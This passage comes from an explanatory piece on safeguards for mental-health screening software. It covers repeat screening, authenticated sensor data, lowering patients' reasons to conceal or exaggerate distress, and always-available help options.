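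Repeating the measurement helps with random errors but much less with concealment. Suppose the clinic in the example screens everyone a second time, the errors in the two screens are independent, and the 14 people who masked their depression mask it again. The second screen catches 21 of the other 30 missed patients, so the total missed falls from 44 to 23. But the number of people wrongly flagged at least once rises from 225 to 394, and the clinic must assess nearly half of everyone it screened. Repetition makes more sense for patients already in treatment, whose clinician can compare each result with earlier ones and with what the patient says. Even then, a steady score should not reassure the clinician, because the patient may have been hiding distress from the start.

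Authenticated sensor data lets a clinic detect later changes to a recording, as an authenticated camera link does in a car. This would stop the relative in the custody dispute from altering a patient's diary after the device had recorded it, and would block some of the attacks on body signals that Wu and colleagues reviewed. It cannot show that the patient was wearing the device or speaking frankly. The expense is easiest to justify where a recording could change a diagnosis or serve as evidence. For a voluntary mood check, the money would be better spent on staff.

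Services can also reduce the reasons to deceive. People have less to fear from a screen if the result goes only to their clinician and never to an employer or insurer. They also gain less by exaggerating if a flag leads only to a conversation, and decisions about sick leave or benefits rest on a separate assessment. Neither measure requires changing the model, and both protect honest patients from its mistakes.

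The most dependable safeguard for support apps is help that users can get whatever their score. FDA's committee suggested a button that connects the user to further support, including emergency services, with a single tap. If the button is always visible, it remains available whether the software misses a user's distress or raises a false alarm. Clinics can offer every patient a private conversation and a helpline number, whatever their screening result. Some people who hide their distress will not use these options, so a clinician who is worried about a patient should contact them directly, even if every score has been normal.
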